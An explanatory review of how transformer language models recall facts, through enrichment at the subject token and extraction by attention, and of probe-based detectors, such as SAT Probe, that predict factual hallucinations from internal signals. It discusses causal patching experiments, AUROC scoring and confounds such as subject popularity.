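# Predicting factual hallucinations from the internal signals of fact recall

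## How a language model recalls a fact, and how an error detector is scored

A language model hallucinates a fact when it answers a question from memory, without a supplied document, and produces a fluent answer that contradicts established fact. The wording gives little warning, because an invented birthplace reads like a real one. Researchers have identified parts of the computation that models use to retrieve facts, and several groups have used these findings to build error detectors. These programs take measurements while a model processes a question and estimate the chance that its answer is wrong. This work requires access to a model's internal values, so it concerns models with public weights, such as the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

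Researchers in this field usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, as in (Paris, capital of, France). The model receives the subject and the relation and has to produce the object.

### Tokens, hidden states and layers

These models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA 3.1 8B. The vector for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer changes it by adding two things:

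x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the contribution of attention, and m(ℓ) is the contribution of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. A hidden state is therefore a running sum of the contributions of the layers below.

Attention is the only part that moves information from one token to another. It consists of attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it. The weights sum to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each. A token never receives information from later tokens, which is important for error detection. The MLP layer processes each token separately, and many researchers think it stores most of a model's facts. After the top layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

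### From "LeBron James" to "basketball"

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) uses the example prompt "LeBron James professionally plays". The subject is "LeBron James", the relation is "professionally plays", and the object is "basketball". If we assume for simplicity that every word is one token, "James" is the last subject token and "plays" is the last position, where the model has to produce the answer.

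*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of what happens next. In the early layers, in a step called enrichment, MLPs add many attributes of the player to the hidden state at "James", whether or not the question asks for them. Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the last position. In the upper layers, in a step called extraction, attention heads at the last position use that information as a query to select the matching attribute from the enriched subject and copy it to the last position.

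Geva and colleagues tested the account on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, with about 1,200 queries for each. They mainly used attention knockout, which stops the last position from attending to chosen tokens across a run of neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45% at earlier layers, which is evidence that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. In a finer version of the experiment, on GPT-2, they left only one subject token connected to the last position. The prediction usually held up if that token was the last in the subject's name, but got much worse if it was any other.

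Geva and colleagues tested for enrichment by converting a hidden state into word probabilities, as though it had come from the top layer, and taking the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the tokens from GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The researchers then measured the share of the 50 tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. Setting the early MLP contributions at that token to zero, ten layers at a time, reduced the share in GPT-2 by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention contributions reduced it by less than 30%.

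To study extraction, the researchers examined what attention adds at the last position. For 68.2% of GPT-2's queries and 76.7% of GPT-J's, the top-ranked token in that addition matched the model's final answer in at least one layer. When they cut the attention links to the subject, the GPT-2 figure dropped to 30.2%. The heads do select the answer, since it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state. Extraction also depends on enrichment, because the extraction rate fell by up to 50% when the researchers gave the heads subject states from early layers.

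This evidence has two gaps that matter for predicting errors. Nearly a third of GPT-2's queries showed no such extraction by attention. Geva and colleagues also studied only queries that the models answered correctly, so applying their account to hallucinations requires assuming that a wrong answer shows up as a disruption somewhere in the same process.

Later work has kept this outline but complicated the details. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the interventions across 17 models. Early MLP layers contributed most in the GPT models and most Llama models, but in Qwen models early attention layers also contributed heavily. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers the subject has to pass through. On average, the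 subject needed no further processing after layer 4.6 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and after layer 8 in Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers. No single layer was enough, and for about four facts in five they found a second, deeper set of layers that also produced the answer. They say it is unclear whether a model ever uses this second set in ordinary operation. If it does, a detector that measures one early layer could report a failure that the model later corrects.

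Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic challenge in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained a one-layer transformer on random facts and found that the subject's initial vector already contained its attributes, while the MLP selected the one matching the relation. The same MLP worked without retraining on entirely new sets of facts, once the researchers had set the subject vectors to match. This setup is much simpler than a working language model, but if large models do anything similar, weak MLP activity at the subject need not mean that the attributes are missing.

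### Where the detectors take their readings

Four families of signal have attracted most of the work, and each belongs to a particular place on the route from "James" to "basketball".

| Signal | Where researchers read it | Available before the answer begins? | Can it reflect the relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the subject or other constraint tokens | Attention weights from the last prompt token back to those tokens | Yes | Yes |
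| Strength of MLP activity at the subject | MLP contributions at the last subject token | Yes | Only if the relation comes before the subject |
| Entity recognition | Hidden state at the last subject token, or features extracted from it | Yes | Only if the relation comes before the subject |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden state at the last prompt token, or near the end of a finished answer | Only when read at the prompt | Yes |

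Constraint tokens are the words of a question that a correct answer must satisfy, such as a director's name in a request for a film. In a question about one fact, they are the subject. Yuksekgonul and colleagues read the attention that these tokens receive in every head and layer, so their method measures the extraction stage. MLP strength and entity recognition belong to the enrichment stage. For entity recognition, Hochman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier on the subject's hidden state estimated how much a model had stored about an entity before the model generated any text. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) instead uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a hidden state into sparse features called latents. It identifies some latents that are active for known entities and others that are active for unknown ones.

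Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. It is high when ten sampled answers name ten different cities and low when all ten name Honolulu in different words. Computing it directly requires generating many answers per question, while the probe is meant to estimate it from a single hidden state.

The last column of the table follows from the rule that a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The prompts "LeBron James professionally plays" and "LeBron James was born in the city of" are identical up to "James", so the hidden state at that token is the same in both. A detector that uses only this hidden state must assign both prompts the same risk, even if the model gets one right and the other wrong. If the relation comes first, as in "The birthplace of LeBron James is", the hidden state at "James" can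 differ from one relation to another, but this does not guarantee that it contains useful information about the particular fact.

### Probes, and the score they receive

Most of these detectors are probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property from a model's internal values without changing the model. The common kind is linear. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results, and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

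risk = σ(w · v + b)

Here v is the list of internal values, w the weights, b a constant, and σ the squeezing function. To find w and b, researchers ask the model questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and fit the probe to some of these examples, the training set. They then score it on the rest, the test set. The two sets must be separate because a hidden state in an 8-billion-parameter model has about 4,000 numbers, enough for a probe to fit chance patterns in its training questions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the fitting and scoring over ten random splits. But a random split puts the same relations and the same kinds of subject in both sets, so any pattern specific to the collection also helps the probe on the test set.

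A successful probe shows that the information is present in the values, but as Choe and colleagues point out, it does not show how the information affects the model's output. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, traced probe decisions back to individual attention heads and words, but they caution that the result explains the probe, not the language model's computation.

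Error detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a detector assigns risks of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three wrong answers, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to three right ones. The wrong answer has the higher risk in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except the pair with risks 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

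The AUROC depends only on the order of the risks. Halving every risk leaves it at 0.89, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. This makes detectors easy to compare, but the AUROC doesn't show what share of alarms are justified, which is what a user would most want to know. In the example, a threshold of 0.35 catches all three wrong answers and raises one false alarm, so three in four alarms are justified. If right answers were a hundred times as common, with the same risks as before, the AUROC would still be 0.89, because the share of correctly ordered pairs would not change. But the alarm would sound for three wrong answers and a hundred right ones, so about 3% of alarms would be justified.

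### What a good score can mean

A detector can rank wrong answers above right ones for different reasons. Based on the recall account, we would hope that it does so by detecting a recall failure, in which the model fails to retrieve or select the particular fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model has stored many facts about Obama but outputs the wrong one. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) traces errors to both enrichment and extraction, while *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) focuses on facts that the model has stored but fails to extract.

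The detector may instead be picking up on how obscure the subject is. Cheang and colleagues contrast Obama with "Brenda Johnston", whose birthplace a model may give as "Portland" even if it has stored nothing relevant about her. Obscurity and recall failure overlap, since enrichment can hardly succeed when the model has little information to add, so a detector of obscurity is somewhat useful. But it will flag correct answers about little-known people and miss errors about famous ones, such as the answer that Obama was born in Chicago. This is a practical concern because Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict how well known a basketball player was from the attention weights alone, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65.

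A detector may instead have learned which questions are hard for every model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) separates information about the model from information about the question, such as its domain or format. A model that guesses will answer a two-choice question correctly half the time, but will almost never answer an open question correctly. Hidden states encode the question's wording, so a probe can pick up such differences without detecting anything about retrieval. A predictor given only the question might then do as well as the probe.

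A detector can score well on an ordinary test set by tracking the subject's fame or the type of question, even if it can't tell whether the model will get a particular fact right. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions about famous people correctly, but only 20 of 100 about obscure people. A detector that outputs 1 for every obscure person and 0 for every famous one uses no information about individual facts, yet its AUROC is 0.85. Within either group, it gives every question the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The central question about all four signals is how much of their reported performance would remain if the subject's fame and the type of question were held fixed.

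## Intervention experiments: two points at which recall breaks down

An error detector built on the enrichment and extraction steps rests on the assumption that wrong answers come from a failure in one of them. Yu, Cao and colleagues examined this assumption in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They sorted wrong answers by where recall seemed to fail, then altered the models' internal values at those places.

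### Sorting the errors

Yu and colleagues took their questions from ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts with several wordings for each relation. They kept only relations with a single correct answer per subject, and only answers that begin with a capital letter, which left about 80,000 queries. They ran these on Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, took the most probable capitalised token as each model's answer, and counted an error if that token did not begin the correct answer. They discarded a query when none of a model's 50 most probable tokens was capitalised, so the final sets are well below 80,000. Some of the remaining errors may be words that the model would not have generated on its own, because a lower-case word such as "the" was more probable.

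To check whether enrichment had worked, the researchers used the logit lens, which reads an internal value as though it had come from the top layer. They applied it to the MLP contribution at the last subject token:

I(ℓ, t) = e(t) · LayerNorm(m(ℓ))

Here m(ℓ) is the vector that the MLP in layer ℓ adds at the last subject token, LayerNorm is a rescaling step, and e(t) is the vector that the model uses to score token t as the next word. A high value means that the MLP strongly promotes t. The researchers ranked all tokens by this value in each layer and recorded the best rank that the true answer reached in any layer.

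An error counts as an enrichment failure if the true answer never enters the top 1% of the vocabulary, which is the top 320 tokens in Llama-2 and the top 502 in the other two models. If the answer enters the top 1% in at least one layer, the error counts as an extraction failure.

| Model | Layers | Queries kept | Accuracy | Enrichment failures (share of errors) | Extraction failures (share of errors) |
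|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 50,682 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 41,387 | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | 32,477 | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more enrichment failures because it has less general knowledge than newer models. The accuracy figures don't fit this explanation well, because Pythia answered slightly fewer of its queries correctly than GPT-J but had less than half GPT-J's share of enrichment failures.

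The researchers then measured how well attention at the last position separated the true answer from 100 other tokens that the MLPs had promoted at the subject. Attention separated them less well in both enrichment and extraction failures than in correct answers. This makes sense even for enrichment failures, since the heads can't select an attribute that the early layers never supplied. Poor selection by attention therefore doesn't by itself identify an extraction failure.

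Training shows a similar dependence. In 32 saved versions of a smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the lower MLPs learned to promote true answers during roughly the first half of training. The upper attention layers began to select those answers only after that.

### How far to trust the 1% rule

An answer passes the rule if it enters the top 1% in even one of 32 layers, which can easily happen by chance. If each layer ranked tokens independently at random, a given token would enter the top 1% at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. For GPT-J's 28 layers, the figure is about 25%. If true enrichment failures pass at these rates and are counted as extraction failures, correcting for this would reduce the extraction share from 78% to about 70% in Llama-2, from 70% to about 58% in Pythia, and from 33% to about 11% in GPT-J.

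These corrections are only a guide, because layers are not independent. If neighbouring layers rank tokens similarly, an answer has fewer separate chances to pass by luck. An answer could also pass without knowledge of the fact if an MLP promoted country names in general whenever the subject was a place, since this would push the right country into the top 320 along with many wrong ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens is only an approximation, particularly in early layers, so the rule may also miss an answer that the MLPs have supplied in some other form.

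The vast majority of correctly answered queries pass the test, which suggests it seldom misses successful enrichment. It would be more useful to check how often, for the same subject, a wrong answer of the same type also passes, such as a different country. If wrong countries pass nearly as often as right ones, the test measures the type of answer rather than knowledge of the fact.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) provides separate evidence that models store some of the facts they get wrong. It studies how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, affects factual recall. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable token, it can give a wrong answer while assigning a low probability to the correct one. Rewarding the model's own rare correct answers made it recall such facts reliably, without adding new knowledge. This supports the idea that some errors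 involve facts that are stored but hard to retrieve. It doesn't locate the obstacle in any particular layer, and the method works only if the model occasionally produces the right answer.

### Swapping internal values between runs

The logit lens shows what the MLPs promote, but it can't show whether a component caused the error. To test that, Yu and colleagues used causal patching, which means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another and seeing how the output changes. Their procedure has three runs.

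1. They run the original prompt, for which the model gives a wrong answer o′ instead of the true answer o. They store the internal values and compute y = log [p(o′)/p(o)], which is positive because the wrong answer is more probable.
2. They add random Gaussian noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens and run the model again, which gives a new ratio y′. They keep only noise samples that make the true answer more probable than the wrong one.
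3. They repeat the noisy run, but replace one internal value with its stored counterpart from the first run. This gives a third ratio, y″.

Suppose y is 2, y′ is −1 and y″ is 1. Putting back a single value from the original run has undone most of the improvement, so the component that produced it contributes heavily to the error. The natural measure of its indirect effect is

IE = y″ − y′

which is 2 in this example. Averaging over queries and noise samples gives the average indirect effect of each component.

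The paper prints the formula as y″ − y, which would give −1 here and doesn't match the runs as the paper describes them. This slip shouldn't change which layers stand out, because y and y′ stay the same whichever component the researchers swap, so the two formulas differ by a constant. The paper also gives the condition for keeping a noise sample as y′ < 1, although the true answer is more probable only when y′ is below 0. If the researchers applied the condition as printed, some of the runs they treated as truthful still gave the wrong answer a higher probability.

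For enrichment failures, the largest effects came from lower-layer MLPs at the last subject token. For extraction failures, they came from upper-layer attention at the last position of the prompt. This agrees with the sorting by logit lens, but the researchers measured MLPs and attention only at those respective positions, so they could not have detected effects of either component elsewhere in the prompt.

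There is some evidence that late MLPs also contribute to recall errors. Yu and colleagues identify them as among the most important contributors in another part of their analysis. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* compares successful and failed recall of facts that a model has stored. In failed cases, the model still extracted some knowledge around layer 20, but MLPs near the top then suppressed the right answer. A detector that looks only at attention could miss such errors because attention has partly worked.

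In the second run, noise can weaken the wrong answer until the true one is more probable than it, even if a third answer is more probable than both. Noise can't supply a missing birthplace for an obscure person, so for enrichment failures in particular, the experiment may be better at locating what produces the wrong answer than what was missing.

### The trouble with random noise

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that how the subject is corrupted can affect the result. They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, either adding Gaussian noise to the subject or replacing it with a similar subject, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". They then restored the original MLP values at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time, to find which layers brought the original answer back.

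With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapped subjects. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encounters on real text, and so damages the mechanism being studied. They found tentative evidence for this in a different task, where the model has to work out which of two people received something. Certain heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the right name, but under noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Even so, Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

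Restoring several layers together exaggerates the peak further. When Zhang and Nanda patched one MLP layer at a time, using noise, they saw only a weak peak. Restoring windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may do something together that none does alone, but a tall peak for a window is weak evidence about the layer at its centre.

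Only some of these objections apply to Yu and colleagues. They used noise, so the early MLPs may look more important in their results than they are. But they describe swapping one value at a time, which avoids the window problem. Their log ratio also equals the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers, which Zhang and Nanda recommend over plain probability. Zhang and Nanda tested prompts about known facts and restored the right answer, whereas Yu and colleagues restored a wrong one. A direct check would be to replace the subject with another that has the same true answer and that the model gets right, such as a different person born in the same city.

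Choe and colleagues found another problem with noise-based tracing. In a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention at the last subject token recovered much of the answer, with the effect concentrated in the fourth layer. Yet when they restored the subject's state and corrupted only those attention layers, the recovery hardly shrank. They concluded that the second method had not fully suppressed attention, and a cruder test that set the output of five layers to zero supported the first result. Redundancy could also explain the mismatch, since restoring one component can be enough to recover an answer even if the model has other ways to reach it.

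### Differences in the answers, repair and prediction

The two kinds of failure also differ in ways that can be seen from outside the model. In enrichment failures, the subject tends to be little known and the wrong answer is often nonsensical. In extraction failures, the subject is often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the true one. Yu and colleagues also report that the two kinds differ in robustness to perturbed input and in the model's uncertainty about its answer.

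The most important difference for error detection is how well known the subjects are, because a signal of failed enrichment will usually appear when the subject is obscure.

Yu and colleagues also designed a repair method targeting the recall steps they had identified. It reduced hallucinations on several open-domain question-answering datasets and did better than the baseline methods. This is evidence that the components matter for factual accuracy, but weaker evidence that the errors were sorted correctly, because an intervention can improve answers even if some errors were misdiagnosed.

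The researchers also tested prediction with GPT-2 XL. For each question, they estimated how much the model's internal components affected the probability of its own answer, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. They then trained a linear classifier on 4,800 such effects to separate right answers from wrong ones. It was correct 70.7% of the time on ParaRel, 69.8% on Natural Questions (real Google searches) and 60.8% on TruthfulQA (questions designed to elicit false answers), compared with 50% for guessing.

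A classifier that used only the top-layer hidden state at the last token scored 62.1%, 56.6% and 50.4%. So measuring causal effects helped, but it beat the best alternative on each dataset by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Those alternatives used gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer's probability is to small changes in each internal value. The hidden-state classifier's near-chance score on TruthfulQA comes from an old, small model, but it shows how much a detector's score can depend on the questions.

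### How far the two steps hold in other models

Most of this evidence comes from English prompts. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) ran similar experiments on XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5 in a range of languages, again with correct answers only. When they added noise to the subject, restoring MLPs at the last subject token had a strong effect in EuroLLM and mT5. XGLM showed no such effect in its early layers, even in English.

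Extraction was also different. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLPs played a large part in producing the answer at the last position. To check that they weren't just passing on an answer that attention had already extracted, the researchers counted cases in which an MLP raised the answer to first place before any attention layer did. This happened in most languages, but in English attention still dominated. In mT5, which processes the question with one network and generates the answer with another, the attention between the two networks was mainly responsible for extraction.

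Fierro and colleagues then transplanted the last token's hidden state from an English prompt into a prompt in another language. In many cases, the transplanted state determined the output language and the subject of the second prompt determined the fact. For example, inserting the state from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt about the capital of Germany should produce the English name "Berlin". They conclude that enrichment is largely independent of language and that extraction is language-specific. If so, a model that answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Turkish may have enriched the subject equally well both times, and a detector that reads the subject's hidden state would have little chance of distinguishing the two cases.

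Masked diffusion models differ more, because they fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and each token can receive information from both sides. A relation can therefore influence a subject that comes before it. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced recall in one such model, LLaDA-8B, and replicated the main findings in a second, Dream-7B. They replaced the subject with the mask symbol, which appears throughout these models' training, and so avoided the main objection to adding Gaussian noise.

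The researchers found that attention in layer 0, the first layer, brings the wording of the relation into the subject's position, and that the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 look up the fact from the combined subject and relation. Restoring only layer-0 attention recovered 24% of the answer's lost probability, restoring only those MLPs recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. When the researchers limited the subject tokens' layer-0 attention to the relation, 84% of that layer's effect remained.

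Guo and colleagues also found a second peak in layers 18 to 25 when they restored ten layers at a time. When they tested layers one at a time, no MLP in either region had an effect above about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. They concluded that the late peak was the sum of many small, redundant contributions, which is another example of the window problem.

A detector for a masked diffusion model could therefore get information about the particular fact from the subject's hidden state, even when the relation comes after the subject. Guo and colleagues didn't test error detection, but they used the subject's state to search for facts about the same entity. When they removed the information that layer 0 had brought in from the relation, the search still found the right entity every time, but its accuracy in choosing among four relations fell to chance.

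### What each failure should look like to a detector

When enrichment fails in a left-to-right model, the failure should already be visible at the last subject token. MLP activity there should be weak or unusual, which is the reason to measure its norm, and an entity-recognition probe should classify the name as unknown. Attention to the subject may also be low, because there is little for the heads to select. Repeated answers should vary in meaning if no stored attribute favours one of them, but they could still agree if the model defaults to a common guess, such as a large city for any birthplace.

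When extraction fails, the readings at the subject should look normal, so any warning has to come from the last position, the pattern of attention or the late layers. Total attention to the subject may not help, since a head can attend strongly to the right subject and copy the wrong attribute. Semantic entropy should be high when the true answer and a wrong one are closely matched, and low when one wrong association dominates. Later studies make a related distinction between associated hallucinations, which depend strongly on what the model has stored about the subject, and unassociated ones.

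As a rough estimate from the shares that Yu and colleagues report, a detector that reads only the last subject token could register a recall failure in about 22% of Llama-2's errors, or 30% after correcting for chance. In GPT-J the figures would be 67% and 89%. If such a detector does well on a model whose errors are mostly extraction failures, it is probably using something else, such as the kind of subject that tends to come with hard questions.

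## Prediction studies: attention to the subject and other constraints

Most of Llama-2 7B's recall errors seem to arise at extraction, so a detector meant to catch them has to measure signals at the last position. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built such a detector, SAT Probe, which predicts errors from how strongly that position attends to the constraint tokens. They tested it on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In their data, weak attention was associated with wrong answers, though they point out that the opposite was possible, since a model might have attended more to the subject when it was about to hallucinate.

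### Questions as sets of constraints

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a factual question as a set of constraints:

{(C₁, V₁), (C₂, V₂), …, (C_K, V_K)}

C_k stands for the tokens that name the constraining entity. V_k is a verifier function that returns 1 if the answer satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is a factual error if any verifier returns 0.

The request "Name a film directed by Ang Lee that won the Golden Lion" contains two constraints. The tokens of "Ang Lee" form the first, and its verifier checks the director. The tokens of "the Golden Lion" form the second, and its verifier checks the award. *Brokeback Mountain* satisfies both, while *Life of Pi* satisfies only the first.

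This description separates partly wrong answers from wholly wrong ones. It also measures difficulty by the number of answers that satisfy all the constraints. When the researchers asked for words with a given first and last letter, the models did worse on letter pairs that few English words fit.

### From attention weights to a probability

For every head h and layer ℓ, SAT Probe takes the attention weight A from the last prompt token to the constraint. If the constraint has several tokens, it keeps the largest weight:

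A(ℓ, h, C) = max over c in C of A(ℓ, h, c)

The last token of a name usually receives the most attention, but there are exceptions. For the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., the model attended mainly to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr.".

The result is one number per head and layer, which makes 1,024 numbers for the 7B model, 1,600 for the 13B model and 5,120 for the 70B model. A logistic regression turns them into the probability that the answer satisfies constraint k:

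p(k) = σ(w · A(C_k) + b)

For several constraints, the method multiplies the probabilities:

p(all) = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(K)

Suppose that, for the film request, the probe gives a probability of 0.8 that the answer meets the director constraint and 0.5 that it meets the award constraint. The product is 0.4, so the estimated risk of an error is 0.6. The rule assumes that the constraints fail independently. Without that assumption, the true probability of a correct answer could be anywhere from 0.3, if they tend to fail separately, to 0.5, if they tend to fail together.

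In one dataset, constraints do fail together. The model must name a book by a given author from a given period, and if a search of Wikidata (a public database of facts) finds no such book, both constraints count as failed. The product is then likely to be too low. This matters more for the estimated risk than for the AUROC.

### Results on Llama-2

The researchers assembled ten datasets with over 40,000 prompts. Seven have one constraint and three have two. Basketball players, football teams and films account for 78% of the prompts. The researchers worded many prompts so that the next token should begin the answer, as in "The player was born in". For questions with a single right answer, the model's reply had to start with exactly the expected tokens to be counted as correct.

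They compared SAT Probe with three other predictors:

- confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer
- popularity, the number of links to the entity's pages on Wikipedia and related sites, which they had for only four datasets
- a combined predictor, which adds confidence to the attention weights

Each cell below gives the values for the 7B, 13B and 70B models in that order.

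| Question | Prompts | Share correct | AUROC, SAT Probe | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, popularity | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 13,631 | 0.18 / 0.22 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.82 / 0.86 / 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 8,825 | 0.13 / 0.18 / 0.38 | 0.79 / 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.85 |
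| Film's director | 12,197 | 0.58 / 0.71 / 0.86 | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.67 / 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.88 / 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 2,813 | 0.22 / 0.24 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.74 / 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.85 |
| Person's mother tongue | 919 | 0.48 / 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 0.80 / 0.82 | – | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Person's citizenship | 958 | 0.63 / 0.60 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.51 / 0.58 / 0.58 | – | 0.76 / 0.76 / 0.70 |
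| Organisation's headquarters | 756 | 0.61 / 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.75 / 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.77 / 0.74 | – | 0.84 / 0.82 / 0.77 |
| Book by author and period | 1,492 | 0.13 / 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.77 / 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.73 / 0.83 / 0.76 | – | 0.82 / 0.87 / 0.86 |
| Nobel winner born in a given city | 1,290 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.74 / 0.75 | – | 0.78 / 0.74 / 0.73 |
| Word with given first and last letters | 1,352 | 0.29 / 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.63 / 0.63 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.57 / 0.66 | – | 0.69 / 0.69 / 0.80 |

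Confidence did better than SAT Probe in 17 of the 30 comparisons and worse in 12. It did better on most questions about one fact, while SAT Probe did better in six of the nine comparisons with two constraints. The combined predictor was best or joint best in 26 of the 30, so attention carries some information that the answer's probability doesn't. In some cases the model was confident and wrong while giving almost no attention to the constraint.

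The near-perfect scores for mother tongue deserve some suspicion. Accuracy improved from 7B to 70B on every dataset except this one. A larger model ought to know more people's languages, so many of the errors may have a cause other than missing knowledge. For example, the model may have answered in a form that exact matching rejects, such as "the French language" instead of "French". In that case, the probe would partly be predicting how the model phrases its answer.

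To see how useful the rankings would be in practice, the researchers also measured the error rate among the 20% of answers that each predictor rated most reliable and the 20% it rated least reliable. The table shows the results for the 70B model on the datasets with popularity figures, with the answers rated most reliable first in each cell.

| Question | Errors overall | SAT Probe | Confidence | Popularity | Combined |
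|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 34% | 6% / 73% | 1% / 88% | 7% / 59% | 1% / 88% |
| Football team's founding year | 62% | 28% / 91% | 24% / 95% | 27% / 86% | 18% / 95% |
| Film's director | 14% | 5% / 34% | 4% / 34% | 10% / 17% | 3% / 39% |
| Song's performer | 56% | 20% / 89% | 17% / 97% | 35% / 71% | 15% / 96% |

For basketball players and football teams, popularity was about as good as SAT Probe at picking out the most reliable answers, but the probe was better at finding the unreliable ones. When a model is usually wrong, even the answers that the probe rates highly are often wrong. The 7B model answered 12% of the Nobel questions correctly, and about nine in ten of the answers that SAT Probe rated most reliable were wrong.

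SAT Probe can also estimate which of two constraints an answer violates, which a single confidence value can't do. How well this works depends on the constraint. For the 13B model, the probe scored 0.93 on whether a word began with the right letter but only 0.61 on whether it ended with the right one. On the book questions, it scored 0.87 for the author and 0.70 for the period.

### Stopping a doomed answer early

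SAT Probe uses attention weights from each layer, so it can warn of an error before the model finishes computing. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on single-constraint questions by training probes on the attention weights up to a chosen layer. For the 7B and 13B models, stopping early did not lower average performance, and on most datasets it halved the computing time for failed answers. The 70B model's later layers added some information, so stopping early reduced performance slightly. A system could use such a warning to decline a question or pass it to a larger model.

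Much of extraction takes place in the upper layers, so if the lower half of the network is enough to predict the error, SAT Probe may not be measuring extraction. It may instead rely on something the model computes earlier, such as whether the name is familiar.

### Popularity, marked tokens and the "generalized" predictor

Attention weights can predict how well known a basketball player is, which gives some support to this suspicion. The correlation held in all three models, although the researchers included only the 4,022 players with at least 15 site links because they found little meaningful signal among the others. So attention weights vary with fame even among fairly well-known players.

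SAT Probe beat popularity, measured by site links, in all 12 comparisons, though only by 0.77 to 0.76 for the 70B model on football teams. Attention could simply be a better measure of familiarity than site links, so these results don't show that the probe detects anything more. Site links are a crude measure of how much a model has learned about somebody. The basketball list, for example, includes the singer R. Kelly among its most popular players, and he owes his site links mostly to music.

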